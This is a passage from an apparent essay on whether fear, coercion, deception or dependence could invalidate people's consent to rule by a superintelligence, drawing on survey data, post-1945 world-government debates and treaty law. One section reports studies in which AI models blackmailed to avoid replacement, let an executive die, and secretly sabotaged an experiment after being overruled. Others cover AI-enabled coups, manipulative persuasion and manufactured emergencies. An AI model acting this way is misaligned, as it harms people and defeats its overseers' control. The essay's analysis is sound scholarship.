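| Legitimacy: people can assess the reasons for its decisions | Software that advises judges on sentencing | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability: it must answer for what it does | Central banks | Fails for now, but technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down | The Roman dictator | Depends on unsolved technical problems |
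| Non-domination: people can effectively contest its power | The European Commission | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity: it does only what lower levels cannot | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience: its failure would not bring down everything else | Financial regulation since 2008 | Structural failure that better design might fix |

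Roman dictatorship and central banking show why limits on human institutions sometimes hold. In an emergency, Rome could give one man full authority for up to six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. He was no stronger than the rest of Rome combined, and he had to go on living among people who expected him to step down. Central banks are expert and independent, but legislators can look at the inflation rate, question the governor and appoint a different one.

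Legitimacy, accountability and non-domination can each normally work as a check when another is weak. A central bank's reasoning may be hard to follow, for instance, but its governor can still be replaced. Rost argues that with a superintelligence all three would fail together, because they all depend on people's ability to judge what the ruler is doing. This suggests that a committee, a court and an audit office would not be three separate safeguards if they all relied on the superintelligence to explain itself.

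Rost thinks better design could fix two of the four structural failures. Using several AI systems that check one another could reduce the danger of relying on one. Independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the system's mandate, although he expects steady pressure to widen them. Legislatures might keep handing over new tasks because the system did the first one so well. The system might exceed its powers in a crisis and get approval afterwards. Some problems also have no clear boundary, so a system in charge of laboratories could plausibly claim to need control of university budgets.

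Rost thinks the failures of legitimacy and non-domination need new political theory. This depends on the claim that people could not follow the system's reasoning even with full access to it. He concedes that if better tools could reveal the reasoning, the failure of legitimacy becomes a technical problem. People may also be able to check many decisions without following the reasoning. For example, police could search a secret laboratory the system had identified and find the virus, even if no one ever understood how the system found the laboratory.

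This is a conceptual study of a system that does not exist, so it contains no evidence about how such a system would behave. Rost takes his conditions from democratic and republican theory, and a critic could say that a ruler far more intelligent than its subjects was bound to fail them. He answers that the same conditions give mixed results for existing institutions. This shows that the conditions can distinguish between institutions, but not that they are the right ones for an emergency. He admits that real institutions do not fully satisfy all six either. He does not compare the system's failures with the harm people would suffer without it, although the voters have to make that comparison.

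### What consent would still add

If one of these arguments succeeded, people could have a duty to obey the superintelligence even though the vote was invalid. Valid consent could still do several things that the arguments cannot, such as letting people choose between the American system and the Chinese one. The vote in the story did not allow that choice because it offered only one candidate.

Consent could also give the AI powers that the emergency does not justify. If people wanted it to run schools or pensions too, they would have to agree to that, and the earlier questions about fear and fairness would apply to their agreement.

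Estlund thinks people's commitment to obey has value apart from whether they actually obey, and compares this commitment to a wedding vow. Although Hume has doubts about the original contract, he calls consent the "best and most sacred" foundation of government where it exists.

Consent can also bind people after the need that prompted it has ended. Suppose a vaccine makes the virus harmless after six years. On Wellman's account, people would no longer owe the AI their share of that rescue, and on Raz's they would no longer need its help in deciding when to fly. But if they had validly promised to obey it for a fixed term, that promise might still bind them until the term ended. An AI whose authority rested only on their need for it would lose its authority over laboratories unless it could point to some other danger.

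## How fear changes what people will accept

If the vote in the story is valid, it could bind people for decades after the winter that frightened them. A woman who votes yes while terrified may be making a judgment she would stand by in calmer times, or she may be in a state that will pass. No electorate has faced her choice, but researchers have measured what Americans were willing to give up after the attacks of September 2001, and what people in 15 countries were willing to give up during Covid-19. The debate over world government after 1945 is a closer parallel, because people on both sides feared the end of civilization and some wanted to force the unwilling to join.

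### Americans after September 2001

Davis and Silver (2004), in *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, used a national survey from shortly after the September 11 attacks to study how Americans traded liberty for safety. They found that the more threatened people felt, the less they supported civil liberties. People who distrusted the government were less willing to make the trade, however threatened they felt.

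Threat and trust together made a large difference. Someone who felt no threat and never trusted the federal government would be expected to side with liberty on about 70 per cent of the questions, compared with just under 50 per cent for someone who was very worried and always trusted it.

Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002) reported that a majority of Americans would not give up civil liberties for more security, even though 84 per cent were very or somewhat concerned about another attack.

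Davis and Silver also re-interviewed some of the same people in a panel survey, *The Attack on America and Civil Liberties Trade-Offs*, which ran until 2004. In the first round 85 per cent were concerned about another attack, and three years later 80 per cent of those still in the panel were. Because people still felt threatened, the survey cannot clearly show how views change when danger recedes. The share choosing security over liberty in general hardly moved, from 45 to 46 per cent. The share who wanted to limit teachers' freedom to criticize American policy fell from 62 to 47 per cent, while support for national identity cards rose slightly, from 54 to 58 per cent.

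Trust in the government fell much faster than fear. According to a review for the Independent Institute, trust dropped from more than 60 per cent just after the attacks to about 30 per cent by late 2004. People whose trust fell tended to become more protective of civil liberties, whereas changes in how threatened they felt made little difference. These are correlations in a panel that had shrunk to a few hundred people, so they can't prove that lost trust was the cause. But they suggest that frightened people were partly judging whether the government deserved the powers it wanted.

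The respondents were thinking about a government that would protect them from someone else, which resembles case C, where the AI had no part in the danger. In case A, the AI itself makes the threat, and people who gave in to it would not be trusting it.

### Covid-19

The largest study of this kind is *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, by Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2023). They collected about 535,000 responses to a weekly survey in 13 countries between March 2020 and January 2021, and questioned another 13,352 people in depth in seven countries early in the pandemic. Their main question was how far people agreed, on a scale from 0 to 10, that they were willing "to sacrifice my own rights and freedoms during a crisis like the current one" for the health of the whole society. They counted any answer above 5 as willing. At the beginning of the pandemic, 77 per cent were willing on average,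 ranging from 42 per cent in Japan to 83 per cent in China.

Worried people might differ from calm people in many other ways, so simply comparing them would not show what fear does. Alsan and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. First, they used short-term jumps in local deaths, which made people in one region more worried than people elsewhere. They estimated that raising worry by one standard deviation (roughly the gap between an average person and someone more worried than five-sixths of the population) made people 10.5 percentage points more likely to sacrifice their own rights and 17.4 points more likely to be willing to let the government control the media.

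The second method was an experiment in which half the participants, chosen at random, saw an explanation of how fast the disease could spread, with pictures of overwhelmed hospitals. The extra worry this caused raised willingness to sacrifice rights by 16 points and support for relaxing democratic procedures by 13.8 points. Participants in the control group said, on average, that tracking everybody's phone would have to prevent 55 of every 100 expected deaths before they would support it, and the extra worry lowered that number by about 14. It also made people 22.2 points more willing to download a contact-tracing app, so the effect went beyond opinions.

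In this study, willingness to sacrifice rights dropped by as much as a fifth of a standard deviation as cases and worry fell between March and mid-June 2020. That would be a drop of about 8 percentage points on a yes-or-no question to which about three-quarters of people had said yes. So some of the early support was temporary, but most lasted through the first wave. The link between worry and willingness stayed about as strong throughout.

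People in the poorest quarter of the population were 14 points less willing to give up rights than people in the richest quarter, and Black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans. South Koreans who had fled the North, or whose close relatives had, were also much less willing than their neighbors, and they had particular reason to know what a government can do with powers nobody can take back.

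These figures don't apply directly to the vote in the story, because the main question was about giving up rights during a crisis, while the voters would be giving up self-government permanently. Someone could easily agree to the first and refuse the second.

### World government after 1945

In 1946, less than a year after winning a world war, 54 per cent of Americans wanted the new United Nations strengthened "with power to control armed forces of all nations, including the U.S.", according to Gallup. The bombing of Hiroshima had changed what seemed reasonable. An editorial of the time, *Problem of World Government*, asked whether the desire for freedom from fear would overcome "the traditions of national freedom".

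That June, the United States officially proposed the Baruch Plan, named after the American delegate Bernard Baruch. An international authority would control dangerous atomic activities everywhere and inspect every country, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. In *International Control of Atomic Energy*, Oppenheimer (1948) wrote that short-term success looked unlikely.

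The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to go further and was willing to use threats. He proposed that the United States lead an alliance that would press the Soviet Union to join and would grow into a world government. In October 1945 he wrote that the Soviets might hesitate and then give in. If they still refused after time to think, he wrote, war would be justified, and a pretext for it "would not be difficult to find". In *The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War* (1946), he argued that yielding to every Soviet demand would fail, as it had failed with Hitler. Five American magazines rejected the article before the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists printed it, according to BRACERS, a catalog of his letters. In a May 1948 letter, also quoted by BRACERS, he wrote that he did not think the Russians would yield without war, and that a war would be worth it.

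Critics have accused Russell of calling for a preventive atomic war. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, replies that Russell proposed only a conditional threat, which he hoped would make war unnecessary. This is a fair defense against the charge of wanting war, but it doesn't show that the Soviet Union would have consented, because a conditional threat is a means of coercion. In Hobbes's terms, Russell's world government would have been a commonwealth by institution for its Western members, who feared what atomic weapons would do to everyone. For the Soviet Union, which would have joined because it feared those members, it would have been a commonwealth by acquisition.

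Albert Einstein shared Russell's goal but not his method. He wanted to invite the Soviets to join, go ahead without them if they refused, and design the organization so that they could join later. Blitz thinks this would have left the main obstacle in place. He also faults Russell for never answering George Kennan, the American diplomat, who warned in 1947 that open threats could leave the Soviet government unable to back down even if backing down was sensible.

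American enthusiasm for world government lasted several years. By mid-1949, twenty state legislatures had passed resolutions endorsing it, and 91 members of the House of Representatives had sponsored one that made world federation a "fundamental objective" of foreign policy, according to History News Network. The movement peaked then. The Cold War was getting worse, and once fighting broke out in Korea, world government began to look "increasingly utopian", according to an article for PeaceVoice.

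Support faded even though the danger had not passed. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, so an atomic war with the United States had become possible just as the movement began to decline. Resolutions are a rough measure of public opinion, and we would need answers to the same poll question over several years to know how many people changed their minds. Still, the pattern differs greatly from the early months of Covid-19, when willingness fell along with the danger.

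In *The Illusion of World Government* (Foreign Affairs, April 1949), the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr argued that nobody can create a government by decree, because its authority comes mainly from an existing community and only secondarily from law or force. Fear of destruction cannot create that community. Peoples have often united because they feared a common enemy, but he knew of no case in which they had united because they feared one another. According to Sabella, in *The Peril and Promise of World Community*, Niebuhr still thought that people must either take the risk of building a world community or stay trapped in cycles of global war.

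Fagley's *World Government vs. World Community*, an essay from the same period (republished in the magazine *Providence* in 2021), supports him with an American example. The first Federalist papers, which urged Americans to unite under the Constitution, dwell on specific threats from Britain, France and Spain. Fagley thinks concrete fears like these have helped to found governments, but an abstract fear of war has not. By 1950 Americans again had a concrete fear, but it was of the Soviet Union, which a world government would have had to include.

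If Niebuhr and Fagley are right, the source of the danger affects whether people would give consent and stick to it, as well as whether that consent is valid. A cult that made a virus would be a common enemy, and fear of it might hold the world together for a while. Rival states in an arms race would be in the same position as the rival powers of 1949. In case A the common enemy is the AI, so fear would give people a reason to unite against their would-be ruler.

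A superintelligence might not need the community that Niebuhr had in mind. Human governments rely on most people obeying willingly, since they can't put a police officer in every house. A system that could watch every laboratory and ground every plane might manage without much goodwill. Niebuhr accepted that tyranny can sometimes impose a government. But imposing one would give the AI only power, and if he is right about where authority comes from, people who still distrusted one another could not give it authority by voting out of fear.

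### Distorted judgment or a correct response

Alsan and colleagues describe their results with a simple model. A person gives up a liberty when the risk she perceives, *R*, exceeds *c*, the lowest risk that would make the sacrifice worthwhile to her. Fear could make her more willing by raising *R* or by lowering *c*. The researchers did not try to separate these two effects.

Suppose that in calm times the woman who voted yes would accept the AI's permanent rule only if the chance of civilization ending without it were above 10 per cent (all the numbers here are invented). During the terrible winter she might put that chance at 15 per cent because the evidence supports 15 per cent. In that case her fear has led her to a true belief, and she is applying the standard she always had. Or the evidence might support only 5 per cent, and she believes 15 because she is terrified. Or she might correctly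 believe 5 per cent, but her threshold has dropped to 3. She votes yes in all three cases, so counting the votes would not show which of them had happened.

Fear may have distorted some of the judgements recorded in the American panel. Restricting what teachers say about American policy does little to stop a hijacker, yet 62 per cent supported it in the first months after the attacks. By 2004 it no longer had majority support, although most people were still concerned about another attack. The early support seems to have come more from a desire for unity than from a calculation about risk. But people were not willing to give up every freedom, since 90 per cent defended nonviolent protest even in the first round.

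In the Covid-19 experiment, by contrast, the calmer participants may have been the ones who misjudged the danger. People generally underestimate exponential growth, so the participants who saw the explanation may have ended up with a more accurate idea of the danger than those who did not. It is hard to be sure, because the pictures of hospitals could have frightened people as well as informed them.

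Frightened people also still responded to reasons for protecting their rights. In *The Health of Democracies During the Pandemic*, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues describe an experiment with 8,206 people in five Western democracies. Those randomly assigned to read about civil liberties that China and South Korea had infringed to contain the virus became less willing to sacrifice rights and more worried about losing them in the long term. This is consistent with people weighing two dangers. It also means that their answers depended on which danger had just been described to them, and a superintelligence running in an election could have a lot of influence over what voters read and hear.

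A better test would keep the risk fixed. Researchers could tell people to assume a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and ask what they would accept to avoid it, then ask the same people again during an emergency and after it. If the answers stayed the same, fear would be changing only people's estimates of the risk, which the researchers could compare with those of good forecasters. If people accepted much more during the emergency, fear would be changing their standards. That might still be reasonable, since someone who has just seen forty million people die may understand better what a catastrophe is. Researchers could also test whether people's answers change in the same way when they are frightened about something that teaches them nothing about viruses, such as a shark attack.

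Frightened people who would accept a two-year mandate for a superintelligence but refuse a permanent one are still exercising judgment. If they would accept either just as readily, they probably just want the fear to stop.

Polls from ordinary times could provide a starting point. Citizens for Global Solutions' *Around the World, Global Solidarity and Cooperation are Remarkably Popular* reports a poll in which 40 per cent approved of a world parliament and 27 per cent opposed it. But an elected human parliament is very different from a superintelligence, and none of the surveys described here included a question about rule by an AI, with or without a catastrophe. Alsan and colleagues asked people to rate "having experts, not the government, make decisions" as a way of governing their country. A pollster could replace the experts in that question with an AI system, and tell half the respondents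 that a lethal virus was about to spread.

If Locke is right about extorted promises, the vote in case A would be invalid even if the voters' fear were accurate. Good evidence that fear had distorted voters' judgment would count against the vote in all four cases, including those where the AI is innocent. The distortion would also do more harm here than it did in 2020, because voters who gave a superintelligence permanent control could not take it back once they calmed down, whereas a country that tracked everyone's phone in April could stop in July.

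## How AI could be used to pressure people into accepting

A natural outbreak could frighten people into voting yes without anyone intending it. But an AI that wanted to rule, or people who wanted to rule through one, could pressure voters deliberately. They could threaten people, mislead them about the danger, or make them so dependent on the system that voting no would be ruinous.

Threats and deception affect consent differently. A threatened voter may understand her situation perfectly, but someone has made refusal worse to get her vote. A misled voter may have better options than she realizes. Suppose the AI tells her that a second virus is about to kill half her city, when the police have already seized every sample. Gilbert would presumably say that she has still made an agreement, because she knows she is accepting the AI's rule, unlike Betty, who thought she was giving an autograph.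 The voter's complaint is that the AI lied to get her agreement.

A dependent voter votes yes because the system runs the hospitals and the power grid, and nobody remembers how to run them without it. She may face no threat and believe no lies. Whether her consent is valid depends on how the dependence arose and on whether anyone owes her continued service.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

In 2025 Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to the emails of a fictional company. The model learned from them that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The researchers left it only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in most runs the model threatened to expose the affair.

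Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in scenarios of this kind. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96 per cent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 per cent. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die.

The researchers stressed that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real work usually offers other options. They called the scenario with the emergency alert "extremely contrived".

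Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. Training a model on examples of good behavior in very similar situations reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. Rewriting the examples to include reasoning about values and ethics reduced it to 3 per cent.

The models may have scored perfectly partly because they recognized the test. In its report on Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic says the model often remarked that it was being evaluated, so the company did not trust the results to show what the model would do in a real emergency. Anthropic also concedes that its audits cannot yet rule out a model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

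*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports other misconduct by models from six developers in new simulations. In one, an AI research agent had objected to an experiment that its team then approved. In that role, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly, though all of them sometimes overrode the team openly. The researchers were searching for failures, so these rates don't show how often models behave this way in ordinary use.

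Lynch and colleagues also mention a real incident. A volunteer who maintained a software library rejected code from an AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

These threats are much smaller than the one in case A, where the AI announces that it will release a virus, and they don't show that a model would threaten billions of people to rule. They are closer to the threats against a representative's career or reputation that Article 51 covers. An AI that could read legislators' emails might pressure the people who ratify the vote without the public knowing. The ratification could then be invalid even if the vote itself was free and accurate.

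### Seizing power with few accomplices

People could also use AI systems to seize power for themselves. Taking over a country has required the cooperation of soldiers, officials and other workers, and an attempt could fail if enough of them refused. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group may no longer need this cooperation if AI systems can do those jobs.

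"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that the army or the government later adopts. Or a few people could keep AI's most powerful capabilities, such as planning, hacking and weapons design, to themselves. The paper recommends rules against AI systems that serve one person's power, inspections for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to powerful systems among several institutions.

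The argument makes case B, where the company's directors threaten to release the virus, more plausible. Today the directors would need employees' help, and any of those employees could go to the police. If AI systems did the work instead, the directors could keep the plan secret for longer, and people would have more reason to believe the threat.

Hidden loyalties would create a different problem. Voters could believe they were in case C, accepting the rule of an innocent system, when it took orders from the directors. They would then be much more like Betty, because they would have agreed to be ruled by the AI, not by the directors.

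### What the persuasion experiments found

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. It covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. In most of the conversations, the persuader tried to change someone's view of a British policy. Competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated. The AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. Of the people who had opposed the policy beforehand, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders.

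The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Conversations with more factual claims persuaded people more, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

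Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Covert persuasion over a longer period had much less effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One chatbot quietly argued against its user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The researchers point out that chatbots can't force anyone to have such a conversation, so experiments that assign people to one probably overstate the danger to democracy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared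 in real politics.

None of these experiments asked anyone to accept a ruler. Someone who changes her mind about a tax policy after a 14-minute chat gives up nothing, and she might resist much harder if the question were whether her country should keep governing itself. But the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, so it might also be larger on a subject like engineered viruses, which few voters know much about.

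The reassuring results may also not carry over to an emergency. People may rarely want a chatbot to argue with them about economic policy, but if a virus had just killed forty million people, they would ask the system, without being forced to, what was happening and how to protect their children. Most of the effect fades within ten months, but that would help little if the vote were five weeks away and nobody could reverse it.

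### When persuasion becomes manipulation

A large change of opinion doesn't invalidate consent. If the danger is real and the AI describes it fully and accurately, it has helped the voters, even if their opinion shifts by 21 points. A doctor who tells a patient that his leg is gangrenous also frightens him, but the patient's consent is better informed as a result.

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By this standard, an AI that makes up a second virus is manipulating voters. It is harder to classify an AI that makes 37 factual claims in 15 minutes, roughly the average for unrestricted systems in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues. A voter could inspect any one of those claims, but would not have time to inspect them all before the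 next message arrived.

An AI could also mislead people by omission, for example by truthfully reporting the death toll and the instructions circulating online without mentioning that a vaccine is three months away. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) quotes a researcher who warns that arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead in this way. Voters who accepted permanent rule after such a report would not know that the worst might be over within months.

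People may also be less critical of an AI than of a person. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), all participants chatted with an AI about matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, but some thought they were talking to a human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people assume an AI's position is fixed, so they see no point in arguing with it. They would have even less reason to argue with a system that everyone knew was smarter than they were.

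Telling people about the AI's aims may make it less persuasive, though the evidence is mixed. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, warning people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of British policy issues, found that disclosure reduced persuasion. Its participants could see the chatbot's actual instructions, which are much more informative than a general warning. The topics also differed, and people may be right to keep listening to good evidence against a conspiracy theory even when they know the AI is trying to persuade them.

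An AI campaigning for power could publish its instructions, make its claims slowly enough for people to check them, and include the facts that favor voting no. If doing this would make it lose the vote, there is good reason to doubt that it was winning by argument.

### Manufactured emergencies

A firefighter secretly sets a house on fire, then offers to put out the fire for half the value of the house. The owner rightly fears that the house will burn down if she refuses, but she doesn't know that he started the fire. A roofer who tells her that a sound roof is about to collapse deceives her about the danger itself.

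An AI or its controllers could manufacture an emergency by secretly releasing a virus or by pretending that one is spreading. If they released a virus, they would be doing what the AI threatens to do in case A, while looking like the innocent rescuer in case C. They would already owe people a cure, so they could not rightly demand power in exchange for it. If there were no virus, people could refuse the AI's rule and be no worse off.

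Even without AI, governments have used staged attacks to justify seizing control. Japan's occupation of Manchuria in 1931 began when Japanese officers blew up a stretch of railway near Mukden and blamed Chinese soldiers. League of Nations investigators rejected Japan's claim of self-defense, but their report came out a year after the explosion, when Japan already controlled the region.

The closest rule in treaty law is Article 49 of the Vienna Convention, on fraud. It would directly cover only fraud by a government that made the treaty, not fraud by an AI or a company. But according to a United Nations introductory note, the Convention took fraud as a ground of invalidity from general principles of law, so it is reasonable to ask how the same idea would apply to the vote.

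The fraud has to be what led to the agreement. The woman in the earlier example would accept the AI's permanent rule only if the chance of civilization ending without it were above 10 per cent. If the AI tells her that the chance is 15 per cent when it knows that the evidence supports only 5, she votes yes because of the lie. If the evidence supports 12, the AI has still lied, but she would have voted yes anyway. The Convention doesn't define fraud, so it is less clear whether keeping quiet about the vaccine would count.

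Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, fraud makes a treaty voidable (Article 49), whereas coercion by the threat or use of force makes it void (Article 52). Letting a deceived government choose whether to keep the treaty is sensible when both governments remain independent, because it can decide freely once it discovers the fraud. People under a superintelligence might never discover the fraud, since the AI could control the records. If they did, they would face the same continuing pressure that led the International Law Commission to make coerced treaties void.

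### Dependence

Suppose a country lets an AI system run its hospitals. In the first year, switching it off would cause a few weeks of confusion. Fifteen years later, the staff who knew how to do the work have retired, and switching it off would kill a hundred thousand people in a month. The system's owners then threaten to end the service unless the government accepts the system's rule.

Treaty law would probably not help the country, because Article 52 does not cover economic pressure. Ordinary contract law is more useful. Under section 176 of the *Restatement*, a bad-faith threat to break a contract can also count as improper, so if the owners had promised twenty years of service, a court could treat their demand as duress. Even if they had promised nothing, they encouraged hospitals to rely on the system and knew that patients would die if it stopped suddenly. So although they may be free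 to leave the business, they should give the country enough notice to train replacements. By threatening to leave tomorrow, they are threatening to deny people something they are owed.

The case is harder when nobody threatens to switch anything off. The owners are willing to keep running the hospitals indefinitely, but the system has become so useful that a government hoping to limit its powers would have to accept a long decline in health and income. People may have freely chosen each step toward this dependence without anyone choosing the result. It would be odd to say the owners coerced anyone. But if they had bought up every competitor and discouraged hospitals from training staff, they would be responsible for much of the harm that refusing would cause, as the company in case D is partly responsible for the virus.

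These voters are right about what would happen if they refused, so honest information would not help them. They would need another way to run the hospitals, and their government would have to pay to keep one ready for years while it seemed unnecessary.

### Checking a warning that only the AI can assess

People can check some of what an AI tells them about a virus, because laboratories in several countries can study samples and hospitals can count the dead. They would find it much harder to check a claim that a cult will release a worse virus in the spring, or that the only way to stop it is to give the AI final authority over every government. The AI may be the only one able to assess these claims, and it would gain power if people believed them.

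If an AI wants to rule, its warning about a threat is weaker evidence that the threat is real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people think there is a 10 per cent chance that a cult has a second virus, and that the AI would certainly warn them if the cult had one. If the AI would give a false warning only 1 time in 100 when there is no second virus, its warning raises the chance to about 92 per cent. If it would give a false warning half the time because it wants to rule, its warning raises the chance to only about 18 per cent.

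Rival AI systems are the best answer to this problem. Suppose a system that would lose its influence if the first one took over examines the evidence independently and confirms the warning. If it would always confirm a real danger, but would confirm a false one only 5 per cent of the time, the chance that the danger is real rises from 18 to about 82 per cent. Confirmation from a copy that repeats whatever the first system says would leave the chance at 18 per cent. So voters don't need to understand the evidence themselves, as long as they can find a capable system with no reason to agree.

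Some evidence suggests that one AI system could undo the damage done by another. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed with an AI a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, depending on its instructions, but later corrections reversed the increase. Telling the AI to use only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting the theory. However, people trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy than after it had argued against it.

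The answer assumes that rivals of similar ability exist and that their owners let them speak. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could decide which positions their persuasive systems will argue for. Rivals might also share a flaw from similar training, or agree to divide power between them. A rival that hoped to rule might deny a real danger to keep the first system out of power, so its denial would be weaker evidence than its confirmation. If Bostrom is right that people might have only hours or days to act, a careful second assessment could come too late.

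People may confirm that a danger is real without knowing what caused it. If a superintelligence reports a virus in a particular warehouse and inspectors find it there, the AI may have detected the virus or planted it. To find out which, the inspectors would need evidence the AI could not have altered, such as paper orders for equipment or testimony from the people who delivered it. Governments could arrange now to preserve such evidence. They could also decide in advance that no system may both assess an emergency and take power because of it, though they might then have to exclude the system best able to stop the virus.

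## Whether later acceptance can make the agreement valid

Suppose three years have passed since the vote. Nobody has released a second virus, and most people tell pollsters they are glad the superintelligence governs. If threats or lies made the original agreement invalid, this later acceptance might make it valid. Private law and treaty law treat such acceptance differently.

### Keeping an old agreement or making a new one

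Suppose a supplier threatens to burn down a bakery unless the baker signs a ten-year contract for flour. Since duress usually makes a contract voidable, she can cancel it, or affirm it once she is safe. In American law, she can lose her right to cancel by waiting too long after the threat ends.

If the vote in case A, where the AI threatened to release the virus, was voidable in this way, the AI has had authority for three years. It could keep that authority if people were free to object but didn't. If the vote was void, three years of obedience have given the AI no authority.

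Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, printed in English in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1987), a state loses its right to challenge a treaty if it learns the facts and then either agrees that the treaty is valid or behaves as if it were. This rule applies to the grounds in Articles 46 to 50, which include error, fraud and corruption, but not to those in Articles 51 and 52, on coercion. So a government that discovers it was cheated and carries on as before may be bound by the treaty, but one that signed under an unlawful threat of invasion can still object.

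Hersch Lauterpacht wanted this stricter rule when he drafted the law for the International Law Commission in 1953. He thought a state facing occupation or annihilation could not validly consent. According to Rasmussen, he also wanted the rule to deter aggression. Lauterpacht would have let only the International Court of Justice declare a treaty invalid on this ground, to stop states from inventing threats to escape their treaties.

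His successor, Gerald Fitzmaurice, left the subject out of his draft. He argued that the threat that gets a treaty signed will also get it carried out, and that by the time the victim can safely reject it, much of what was done under it will be irreversible. Humphrey Waldock, who came next, thought that a right to reject the treaty could still become useful if circumstances changed. His 1963 report, published by the United Nations, proposed that the victim could declare the treaty void from the start, end it and claim damages, or affirm it. An affirmation would bind the victim only if it came after the coercion had ended.

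There is a reasonable case for leaving the choice to the victim. In a debate recorded by the United Nations about threats against a state's representative, one speaker pointed out that people may have relied on the resulting treaty in good faith, and that the injured state might prefer compensation to cancellation. After three years under the AI, people may have built hospitals and planned their careers around its rule, and they would not want to be told that none of it had any legal basis.

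According to the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties with commentaries* (1966), a treaty obtained by coercion should be void so that the coerced state can decide, "in a position of full legal equality" with the state that coerced it, whether to keep the terms. If it keeps them, it has in effect made a new treaty. A commentary published by AALCO, an organization of Asian and African states, likewise says that later acquiescence should not reward illegal force.

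The two models can therefore produce the same outcome, but their defaults differ. Suppose people hold a free vote in the fourth year and split evenly. The AI stays if the vote is on canceling an existing agreement, because there is no majority for canceling, but it goes if the vote is on making a new one. A new agreement also lets people renegotiate the terms. They might give laboratories to the AI but take back control of their borders.

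Treaty law's stricter rule fits cases A and B better, since the AI or its directors would otherwise benefit from people's reluctance to reopen a frightening question. Case D, where the company concealed its sale of software to the cult, is closer to fraud. If a journalist uncovered the sale in the third year and governments kept working with the company as before, those governments might, by analogy with Article 45, lose their right to complain about the deception. But the International Law Commission thought that a state loses this right only if it was free to exercise it, and governments that cannot remove the AI may not be free to do so.

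### What a ceasefire can change

A new agreement would not be much better than the old one if people made it because of the same threat. Rasmussen argues that a long ceasefire can weaken the connection between force and a treaty, which helps show when the threat has stopped mattering. He thinks the effect depends on how stable the ceasefire is, whether the aggressor has withdrawn its troops, whether fighting might resume, and what the treaty says.

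For example, Russia and Ukraine could make a valid treaty after decades of ceasefire if their governments had become friendly and ruled out another war, and if both made concessions. But Rasmussen expects that Russia would have to do a great deal to weaken the connection between its use of force and the treaty, because that force was so extreme. If the treaty heavily favored Russia, its terms would themselves suggest coercion.

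Some other lawyers think a treaty is invalid if coercion significantly influenced it, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Red lines in a grey zone*. On that view, a ceasefire would help less. Opinio Juris' *Bombs for Bargains* (2026), which applies the rule to a possible treaty with Iran, requires a direct causal link between the coercion and the treaty and says that a weak bargaining position is not enough. Völkerrechtsblog points out that a ceasefire is not always necessary, because Article 52 does not apply to a treaty that only ends the fighting.

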